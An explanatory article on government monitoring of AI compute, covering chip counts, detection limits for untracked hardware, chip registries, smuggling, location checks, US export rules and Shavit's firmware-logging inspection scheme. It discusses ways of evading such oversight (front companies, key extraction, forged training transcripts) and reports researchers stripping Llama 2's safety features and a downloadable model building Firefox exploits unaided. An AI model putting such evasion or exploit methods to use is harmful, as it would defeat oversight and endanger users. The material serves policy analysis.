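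Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts different chip models in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. Extending the 2025 sales figure to July 2026 at Epoch AI's growth rate, a doubling every nine months, gives about 34 million. The gap is within the usual uncertainty of such estimates, and counting unfinished sites may explain part of it.

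Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The US government could therefore learn where most of it was by questioning those five companies. Geography also helps, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

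The remaining 29% comes to about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The 25,000 A100s needed for a GPT-4-sized run in 90 days equal about 7,900 H100s, so the smaller owners together had enough chips for more than 700 clusters of that size. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database does not identify all of these owners and lists a significant minority of the chips under "Other".

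The 60 or so largest sites account for only about a quarter of the compute, so a list of owners would work better than a list of the largest sites. To catch every training run of GPT-4's size, "large data centre" therefore has to include sites with a few thousand chips. Officials would also need cloud companies' customer records, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use.

### The smallest training run that monitoring can catch

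Shavit pointed out that untracked hardware sets a lower limit on the size of training runs that monitors can reliably detect. Anyone can estimate this limit by applying the hardware formula for training compute to the untracked chips.

Suppose someone collects 1,000 gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, each with a peak of about 165 trillion FLOP per second, and runs them at 30% of peak for 90 days:

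1,000 × 1.65 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and slightly more than the estimate for GPT-3. The 30% figure is generous because the cards would spend much of their time waiting for one another. At 10%, the total would be 1.3 × 10^23.

The table extends the calculation to other hidden hardware, assuming 30% of peak for gaming cards and 35% for AI chips.

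| Untracked hardware | FLOP in 90 days | Share of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gaming cards | 3.8 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 gaming cards | 3.8 × 10^23 | 2% |
| 10,000 gaming cards | 3.8 × 10^24 | 18% |
| 1,000 A100s | 8.5 × 10^23 | 4% |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10^24 | 13% |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10^25 | 128% |

A government can enforce a compute threshold by tracking hardware only if the threshold is well above what a small collection of untracked chips could reach. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 260,000 gaming cards for 90 days, and a collection that large would be hard to buy, power or hide. Even 10^25 would take 26,000. But Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because such models might help people design biological weapons. About 260 gaming cards could pass that threshold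 in 90 days, so tracking AI chips cannot enforce it, and officials would have to rely on developers to report themselves.

The table also suggests that missing AI chips matter much more than exempt gaming cards. Matching GPT-4's training compute in 90 days would take about 7,800 H100s or about 55,000 gaming cards, which would draw about 25 megawatts at 450 watts each. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these were about as fast as H100s, one in fifty would be enough. As long as that many AI chips go missing, adding gaming cards to a register would do little to lower the floor.

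Chips sold before tracking starts also raise the floor. Epoch AI's sales data include about 148,000 A100s for February and March 2022 alone, enough for nearly six GPT-4-sized runs at once. Many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Shavit expected old chips to matter less as new ones became faster. Sales have also grown so quickly that the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's AI compute. That helps a government that only wants to monitor frontier AI. But an old A100 is still as fast as it was when new, and better algorithms let its owner do more with it.

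### Small models, altered models and copies

Some harmful models need little training compute. Shavit's example is a vision model that guides a terrorist's drone. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which outperformed people at the task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training. AlphaFold 2 is useful to biologists, but a model trained with similarly little compute might help someone find new pathogens. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also burden much harmless research.

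Monitors would also miss someone who copies or alters a finished model, like the researchers who removed Llama 2 Chat's safety features for $200. Bogaart and colleagues describe a more recent case in which Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, the security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. Without human help, the model worked backwards from the fixes to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The test ran offline, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. At $5.60 an hour for each H100, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about 22 hours, far too little computing for a system that watches large clusters to detect.

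Monitoring might have revealed GLM 5.3's training run, and a government could then have demanded tests before the developer released the model. After the release, the government could do little by regulating chips. Delivering security fixes faster is the better remedy for this attack. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other policies for such cases, and they recommend compute rules mainly for risks from a small number of general models with very large training runs. They also suggest using the computing power that governments can supervise to protect people from what others do with the rest.

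### Training spread over many sites

The exemption for gaming cards depends on slow links being a serious obstacle. Suppose several groups of computers each train a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters. To combine their corrections, each group has to send about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. This takes about a fiftieth of a second at an H100's link speed, about a third of a second at a gaming card's, and 27 minutes over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. If the groups exchange corrections over the internet after each of 100,000 updates, the transfers alone take five years.

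But the groups may not need to exchange corrections so often. If each could work alone for 500 updates at a time, the transfers would take less than four days. Since before 2023, researchers have been working on how to keep the copies from diverging and losing quality, which is the main difficulty. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues still considered training over very large numbers of scattered computers technically infeasible, but said that nothing fundamental ruled it out and that a determined group might accept the loss of efficiency.

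Spreading a run over several data centres is easier, because they can have fast connections and plenty of AI chips. Shavit's system would still cover such a run, since it tracks individual chips wherever they are, but a rule about single sites might not. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster only if it was in one data centre and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would not have had to report either cluster, although it would still have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations. Trager and colleagues' example limit of 1,000 chips has the same weakness. A developer could rent 999 A100s at each of 26 data centres and have enough to train another GPT-4. Regulators can close this gap by adding up each customer's chips across all sites.

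The largest developers still build enormous sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the biggest, with about 14 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. This suggests that putting many chips at one site still saves time or money. It is weaker evidence about someone who would accept a slower training run to avoid inspectors.

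### Compute used after training

A data centre full of AI chips may be used for many things besides training a frontier model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to run finished models for customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments, not to final training runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's central estimates, less than two-fifths of the 16 million in operation. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose advertisements and recommend content.

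A monitor who counted AI chips would therefore see many being used for ordinary business, and could not infer a dangerous training run from a large cluster. Running models is also becoming more important. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed had grown 2.6-fold.

These changes weaken the case for rules about training runs more than the case for monitoring hardware. A company that wants to serve millions of customers, or run thousands of AI researchers at once, still needs AI chips in data centres, though someone who wants only a few copies of a published model may not.

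### Whether the line still holds

How useful a register of AI chips is depends, as with a compute threshold, on whether a government fears a fixed level of capability or the newest models. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, matching the original GPT-4 took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, which about 1,100 gaming cards could perform in 90 days. In 2023 the same cards would have produced a model closer to GPT-3. A register can no longer keep GPT-4's abilities from a well-funded group, and people can already download far better models.

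Meanwhile, the most capable models have come to need more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which would take about 1.2 million gaming cards. Sastry and colleagues expected this divergence and concluded that compute rules remain useful for as long as the most capable models take the most compute. The threshold is therefore still useful for monitoring the leading developers, though it is a poor way to keep any particular ability scarce. It would stop working for the most capable models too if someone found a way to train them with little compute.

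Monitoring only the chips in large data centres will seem too narrow to anyone who believes, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody can say how large a training run has to be to kill everyone. Unmonitored runs grow more capable every year, and one may eventually be capable enough to do it. Shavit suggests that if large training runs on gaming cards became practical, governments could look for unusual data centres. They could also equip gaming cards with similar monitoring, but this would bring back the intrusion into private computers that he had wanted to avoid. His most promising suggestion is to regulate the high-capacity network switches needed to join thousands of slow-linked cards. Households have no use for these switches, so the rule wouldn't affect them, but it would do nothing about training over the ordinary internet.

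### Privacy and the concentration of power

Other critics consider even the narrow version too intrusive. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for the worry that monitoring AI computing threatens privacy and civil liberties and gives central authorities too much power. Much of modern life depends on computers, so records of what people compute can reveal a great deal about them. Companies would also have to give regulators details that some AI developers hide from most of their own staff. A leak could help competitors or foreign governments, and military data centres are even more sensitive.

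The exemption for gaming computers addresses much of the worry about personal privacy. A cloud company can identify its largest customers from how many chips they rent, how many hours they use them and how the chips are connected, without reading anyone's data. Only direct buyers of huge amounts of compute would have to identify themselves. Sastry and colleagues also hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without learning anything else about it, perhaps from a single bit of information. When they wrote, nobody had shown that this could work securely.

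The economic objection is harder to dismiss. Much of the digital economy's growth came from people who could try things without asking permission. A threshold that affects only giant companies today may cover much of the industry later, as everyone uses more compute. Regulators could raise the threshold, but people who worry that better algorithms will reduce the compute needed to train a capable model will want them to lower it. Sastry and colleagues would use compute controls only against harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and leave the rest to fines and lawsuits.

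Exempting gamers does even less to limit the concentration of power. An official who can approve or stop large training runs has influence over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. Companies may try to turn that influence against their competitors, and a government may use it against its critics. Central records of chips and their users would attract spies. Muehlhauser wanted chips that the authorities could switch off remotely in an emergency, but acknowledged that cyberattacks could disrupt such mechanisms. He also suggested a power switch with no network connection, which an attacker could not reach from outside.

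Shavit argued that the public should also worry about private companies that hold huge numbers of chips without meaningful oversight, and that monitoring could make them accountable to more than the market. The growing share of chips owned by five companies supports his argument, but it also supports the critics, because a government that wanted to misuse its control over AI would need to pressure only a few companies. The risk of misuse therefore depends heavily on the law that creates the monitor. Sastry and colleagues want that law to limit what officials may ask for and whom they may regulate, protect whistleblowers, and give the regulator an internal inspector.

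## Counting and locating AI chips

To track AI chips, a government would have to combine the sales records of manufacturers and their large customers into a registry, add resales and scrapped chips, and verify the entries. Shavit's paper and the 2024 overview by Sastry and colleagues outline such a registry. The United States has since built parts of one, but its purpose is to keep advanced chips out of China, not to limit what anyone trains.

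### One chip from factory to scrapping

Shavit would start counting chips at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips fine enough for efficient AI training. A factory prints a few dozen chips of the H100's size on each silicon wafer. Monitors could count the output by filming the key machines continuously, and would learn of new factories by tracking sales of lithography machines. The companies that cut up the wafers and package the chips are far more numerous, so Shavit wants a chain of custody, in which the last holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.

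Sastry and colleagues would require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer to a ledger that auditors can examine. Neither paper sets out a full procedure, but together they imply roughly these reports:

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry records | How someone might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The factory | Wafers processed and working chips | Count good chips as defective |
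| Packaging | The packaging and testing company | A unique identifier for each chip | Lose chips on the way |
| Sale | The seller and the buyer | The first owner and the site | Buy through a front company |
| Resale | Both owners | The new owner | Sell without telling anyone |
| Move | The owner | The new site | Leave the old address in place |
| Destruction | The owner, with proof | The end of the chip's life | Declare working chips broken |

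Auditors then compare production with what owners declare:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared by owners

Suppose factories have made a million chips of one type. Owners have proved that they destroyed 30,000 and declare that they hold 955,000. The other 15,000 are missing. If they are H100s, they could complete nearly two training runs of GPT-4's size in 90 days. Their identifiers show who last held each one. Shavit proposes that the registry's operators investigate if one owner reports losing a large number of chips at once.

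The identifiers have to be hard to copy, or a smuggler could export a chip and leave a worthless one with the same number in its place. Many chips already carry a serial number that software can read. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add a more secure identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea is to use tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint.

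A factory could also fail to report some of the chips it makes. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after "ghost guns", which are home-made and have no serial numbers. They think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Chips that companies bought before the registry existed are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reliable production count to compare with the owners' declarations.

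Shavit wants a group of governments to run the chip registry for all the others, so that rivals can rely on the same list. Sastry and colleagues would want questions about privacy and misuse settled first, but they note that governments already track people who cross borders and that American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000.

### Checking customers

A registry may list a front company as the owner of chips without showing who controls them. Sellers can reduce this risk by finding out who controls a buyer and what it wants the chips for, and cloud providers can do the same for customers who rent large numbers of chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that a provider that knows its customers can quickly shut down a dangerous AI system and help identify who was running it.

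These checks take time as well as money. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was willing to accept the extra layer if it got the chips to the right buyers.

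Front companies can pass the checks, and a customer can split its rentals among several providers, none of which sees the others' bills. Sellers also lose money if they check customers too closely. In December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government is investigating for smuggling. Huang's position, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), is that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to anyone who diverted chips to China. Even if he is right, a company can follow its procedures honestly and still supply smugglers.

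### Visiting a random sample

An inspector can confirm that an owner still has a particular chip by asking the owner to produce it and comparing its serial number with the registry. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site instead, after removing the storage drives.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for uranium containers. An inspector who checks 230 chips at random has a 90% chance of noticing that an owner has secretly sold 1% of its chips. If the owner has sold only 20 of its 20,000 registered chips, the inspector needs to check more than 2,000 for the same chance. Random checks are therefore much better at catching one large secret sale than many small ones.

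Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover the whole world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. Each would check 1,000 chips a year, and together they would have a 90% chance of detecting any forbidden training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would also have to examine each chip's record of its past work, which today's chips do not keep in the form he proposes. His estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. By July 2026, the world had the equivalent of about 44 million. The number of checks grows in proportion to total computing power, so the same method would now take about 340 inspectors. That is still a small agency, but the method could work only in countries that let the inspectors in.

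### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check can reach far more chips than inspectors can visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

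If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the signal would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

In practice, cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so an honest owner's chip may also look too far away. The check works best with many trusted servers near the data centres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell which side of the Hong Kong–Shenzhen border a chip is on, or which of two neighbouring data centres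 it is in.

The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a small computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. Shavit notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, though this usually damages the chip in ways an inspector would notice. A smuggler may also disconnect the chip from the internet. The missing reply is suspicious, but it does not reveal where the chip has gone, and some secure data centres have legitimate reasons to stay offline.

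### Power use and satellite images

Outside evidence can help find undeclared chips. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts, so an owner who declares 10,000 H100s should be using about 12.5 megawatts, plus cooling. If the site uses 40 megawatts, officials have a reason to ask what else is inside. Satellite images can show a large building, cooling equipment and new power lines, and a government can study the images without the owner's consent. Sastry and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies could add information from secret sources.

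Such clues cost less to gather than inspections, but they are imprecise. Ordinary servers and cryptocurrency miners also use electricity, and the owner may generate its own power. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, so the same meter reading can correspond to different amounts of compute. A few hundred chips in an office building would hardly stand out.

### American export licensing

The US government already learns about many chips when exporters apply for licences. It came closest to a worldwide count in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with the AI Diffusion rule. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In countries outside the closest allies, buyers without special trusted status could have bought up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, according to an official summary reposted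 by The FPS Review. To enforce that cap, officials would have had to keep a running total for each country.

They never did. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

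The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt, but exporters have to report shipments to them. The rule also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

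The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. In 90 days these could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. The rule combines the totals of linked data centres that work as a unit, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by spreading chips over several sites.

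This part of the rule addresses remote use of chips by customers in other countries. No location check can detect this, because the chip may still be where the registry lists it.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software that lets data-centre operators see where their chips are. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia's blog called the software "opt-in" and that the company said it contained no "kill switch". The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location from data the servers send and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

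On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said the software would no longer be voluntary for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date, and said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If they were all H100s, they would make up about 0.2% of the world's AI compute in July 2026.

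The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. The bill provides for checks through facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice of method matters because a smuggler's front company can sign a false statement far more easily than it can fake the delay in a chip's signal.

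The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. His account is plausible, at least for new chips, because Nvidia was already promoting the idea of location software to its customers.

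Companies that support the bill have interests too. Three firms that develop location technology urged Congress in a letter to pass it and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, which cites NBC.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. One accompanying measure would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but last year Nvidia's lobbying helped remove a similar chip measure from that year's bill.

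### How many chips get through

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He gave no number in that answer, and the available figures measure different things.

Prosecutions give a minimum estimate of how many chips have been smuggled. Earlier American investigations concerned more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Vietnam Star. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik. If each chip accounts for $30,000 to $50,000 of a server's price, the first sum represents about 3,000 to 5,000 chips and the second 50,000 to 80,000. These are allegations, not convictions, but they also leave out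 anyone investigators have not caught.

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is many times larger than the $2.5 billion case. Nobody can check this estimate by subtracting known chips from total sales, because the public figures are too rough. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 show 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 4 million more than were running. Most of the difference is probably chips that owners had retired or not yet installed. A 5% error in the sales estimate would be a million H100-equivalents, more than twice the estimated number of smuggled chips. A registry that identified each chip would make the subtraction meaningful, which is a good argument for having one even if it could not stop smuggling.

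A registry that kept track of 98% of 20 million H100s could still miss 400,000, enough for about 50 training runs of GPT-4's size in 90 days. Tracking 98% would be an excellent result for an American official who wants to limit China's total computing power, but a poor one for Yudkowsky, who feared that a single hidden project could kill everyone.

### Who would cooperate

The American measures serve one country's export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in a press release (BIS 2026) that the November rule should prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The release refers to "super intelligence" chips but does not mention any danger from superintelligence. The pause letter's signatories had wanted to stop the AI race, but at the December hearing Scott said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence"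 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

This purpose determines which chips the government counts. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the Chip Security Act by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But most of the world's AI compute stays in the United States, and most companies that train frontier models are based there. A safety agreement would have to start with those chips. It would also have to include the chips that Chinese companies make themselves, which an American export rule cannot cover.

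It also determines who has a reason to help. A cloud company in Malaysia may accept tracking to keep buying chips, and Rudometkin said his firm would install Nvidia's software if that helped win approval. The Chinese government gains nothing from a system designed to keep chips out of China. Its officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible "backdoors", Vietnam Star reported, and in July 2026 Beijing called the planned laws a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The worry about backdoors is reasonable whatever Nvidia says about kill switches, because buyers cannot easily inspect what is built into a chip.

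Under an agreement, China could get something in return. Shavit argues that if governments could verify how buyers used AI chips, they would have less need to ban sales, and chipmakers might regain lost markets. He also wants the chips' security components to have open designs, so that governments that distrust the manufacturer can look for backdoors themselves. The serial numbers and delay measurements that the United States is developing could be useful in such a system, but China would be unlikely to accept records that only Nvidia and American officials could check.

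## Inspecting what the chips were used for

A registry can show that a company keeps 8,000 H100s in a certain building. Over 90 days, those chips could train a model of GPT-4's size or answer customers' questions, and an inspector couldn't tell which by looking at the racks. Enforcing a rule about training requires finding out what the chips computed without exposing the owner's secrets.

Shavit's 2023 paper sets out a way to inspect what AI chips were used for. Later researchers have kept his statistics and much of his reasoning, but several doubt that rival countries would trust his main tool, a log recorded by the chips themselves.

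### The Verifier and the Prover

Shavit calls the party that checks compliance the Verifier and the party that owns the chips the Prover. The Verifier may be a government supervising its own companies, a rival government or an international body. The Prover is a "covert adversary", cryptographers' term for a party that will cheat only if it can still look compliant. The Verifier treats a refused inspection as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would.

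This assumption helps the Verifier. A Prover that wants to keep up appearances has to hide every trace, while the Verifier needs to find only one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the condition under which the risk of discovery deters cheating:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

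A 90% chance of detection might well deter a country that would lose its supply of chips, but it might not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it permanently dominant, because that gain could outweigh any penalty. The Verifier would also have to catch such a government before it finished the model. Shavit bases his calculations on catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. To catch one earlier, he suggests looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size and checking chips continually.

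### Fingerprints on the chips

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each chip in a training run holds part of its parameters and keeps that part up to date. Shavit wants the chip's firmware to record it from time to time:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly stops the chip and copies its part of the parameters to the owner's storage.
2. It calculates a hash of the copy. This is a short code that serves as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash or work out the data from it.
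3. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts.
4. An inspector later reads the hash and can require the owner to produce matching data.

The moment has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. Chips would run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia has used firmware in a similar way, to detect and limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

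The firmware would need to locate a program's parameters in the chip's memory. It would also need to distinguish training from other work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to do this. Until researchers solve that problem, he would exempt some chips and press owners to bring more of them into the scheme over time. Meanwhile, the Verifier could rule out forbidden training only on the chips that the owner had opened to monitoring.

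### The training transcript

A fingerprint does not show how long the run lasted or what data it used. The developer therefore has to keep a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model read it, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The same inputs lead to almost exactly the same parameters, so a true transcript should account for every fingerprint inspectors find. The developer has to keep transcripts for small runs too, because a fingerprint alone does not show whether the run was large.

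Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit starts from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The Verifier picks a few stretches of the run, loads the model saved at the start of each, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It cannot require an exact match because tiny differences between chips make the results drift.

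Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 100 equal stretches, and the Verifier repeats three of them at random. The Verifier has an 88% chance of hitting a false stretch if half the transcript is false, but only a 3% chance if just one stretch is. Even this check takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 100 days on 1,000 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed. Shavit therefore hopes for tests that need less compute and would show when a full repetition is worthwhile.

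Forgery is the harder problem. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the original Proof-of-Learning checks, and Shavit needs a stronger version. In an ownership dispute, the forger never saw the real transcript and wants to spend less than was spent on the original training. A developer hiding a forbidden run, by contrast, has the real transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself.

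Shavit suggests several defences. The developer could be required to start every run from random numbers that the Verifier can reproduce, so that it cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. It could also log a hash of its settings and training data before each run, when it cannot yet know which parameters the chips will record. The Verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses the narrower problem of proving which data a developer used. It presents committing to the data's order in advance as a defence against forgeries that others had demonstrated on small networks. It also notes that Shavit had defined the full transcript problem without solving it.

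Developers cannot easily commit to their data in advance when they use reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts produce much of the training material. Shavit mentioned this complication in 2023. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning in post-training for reasoning models, so his scheme now has a gap in an important part of frontier training.

### How many chips to check

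As with uranium containers, inspectors can check a random sample. If a share *f* of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

provided that every chip involved holds evidence. With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance is about 95%.

Some of the chips used in a run would hold no evidence of it. Each recording may delay all the other chips in the run, so Shavit wants as few recordings as possible. In his example, each chip makes one every ten days on average. A chip that works on a run for *t* days then has a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/10) of recording it, which is 95% after 30 days but less than 10% after one day.

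A developer might therefore try to finish quickly, but a faster run takes more chips. The table starts with a run that occupies 1% of an owner's chips for 30 days, then spreads the same compute over more chips.

| Length of the run | Share of the owner's chips used | Share of those that recorded it | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1% | 95% | 314 |
| 10 days | 3% | 63% | 157 |
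| 3 days | 10% | 26% | 115 |
| 1 day | 30% | 10% | 104 |

Shavit proves that, in general, spreading a run over more chips makes it easier to find. Using fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection, but by less than 5% in the cases he examined.

He also calculated how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year to catch a run of GPT-3's size, 771 for one of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for one of 1.3 × 10^26. The 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit. Data a chip recorded before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there.

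If inspectors treated the world's AI chips in July 2026, about 44 million H100-equivalents, as belonging to one owner, they would need roughly 26,500 checks a year to detect training runs of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and nearly 11 million to detect runs of GPT-3's size. Random inspection is therefore practical for frontier training, but becomes less practical whenever better algorithms force governments to lower the compute limit.

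### What the rules could cover and how secrets stay secret

With a verified transcript, the Verifier could check several kinds of rule:

- **Total compute:** whether the run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP.
- **Training data:** for example, whether the text included code for breaking into computers.
- **Training method:** for example, how much of the training was reinforcement learning.
- **Test results:** whether the finished model exceeds an agreed level of ability on tests chosen to reveal it.

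A rule could also combine these, for instance by limiting the test scores of any model that had received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. Governments could use such rules to require reports, approval for large training runs, or safety training before release. These options go well beyond the pause letter, which set a single threshold at GPT-4. But Shavit admits that nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities a given amount of training will produce, so a developer could obey a badly chosen rule and still build a dangerous model.

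The Verifier would never see the transcript itself. The developer would first hand over only hashes of it. For the full check, the developer would load the real data onto a small group of computers with no outside connection, which both sides would guard together or leave to a third party. These computers would confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and test the model against the rules. They would report only whether the developer passed.

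Shavit called his paper a high-level design, not a finished system. The design works only if dangerous models continue to need large training runs, and it cannot detect training runs small enough to do on untracked chips. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by then lacked the security features it requires, and newer chips do not keep the log either.

### From chips that report on themselves to outside devices

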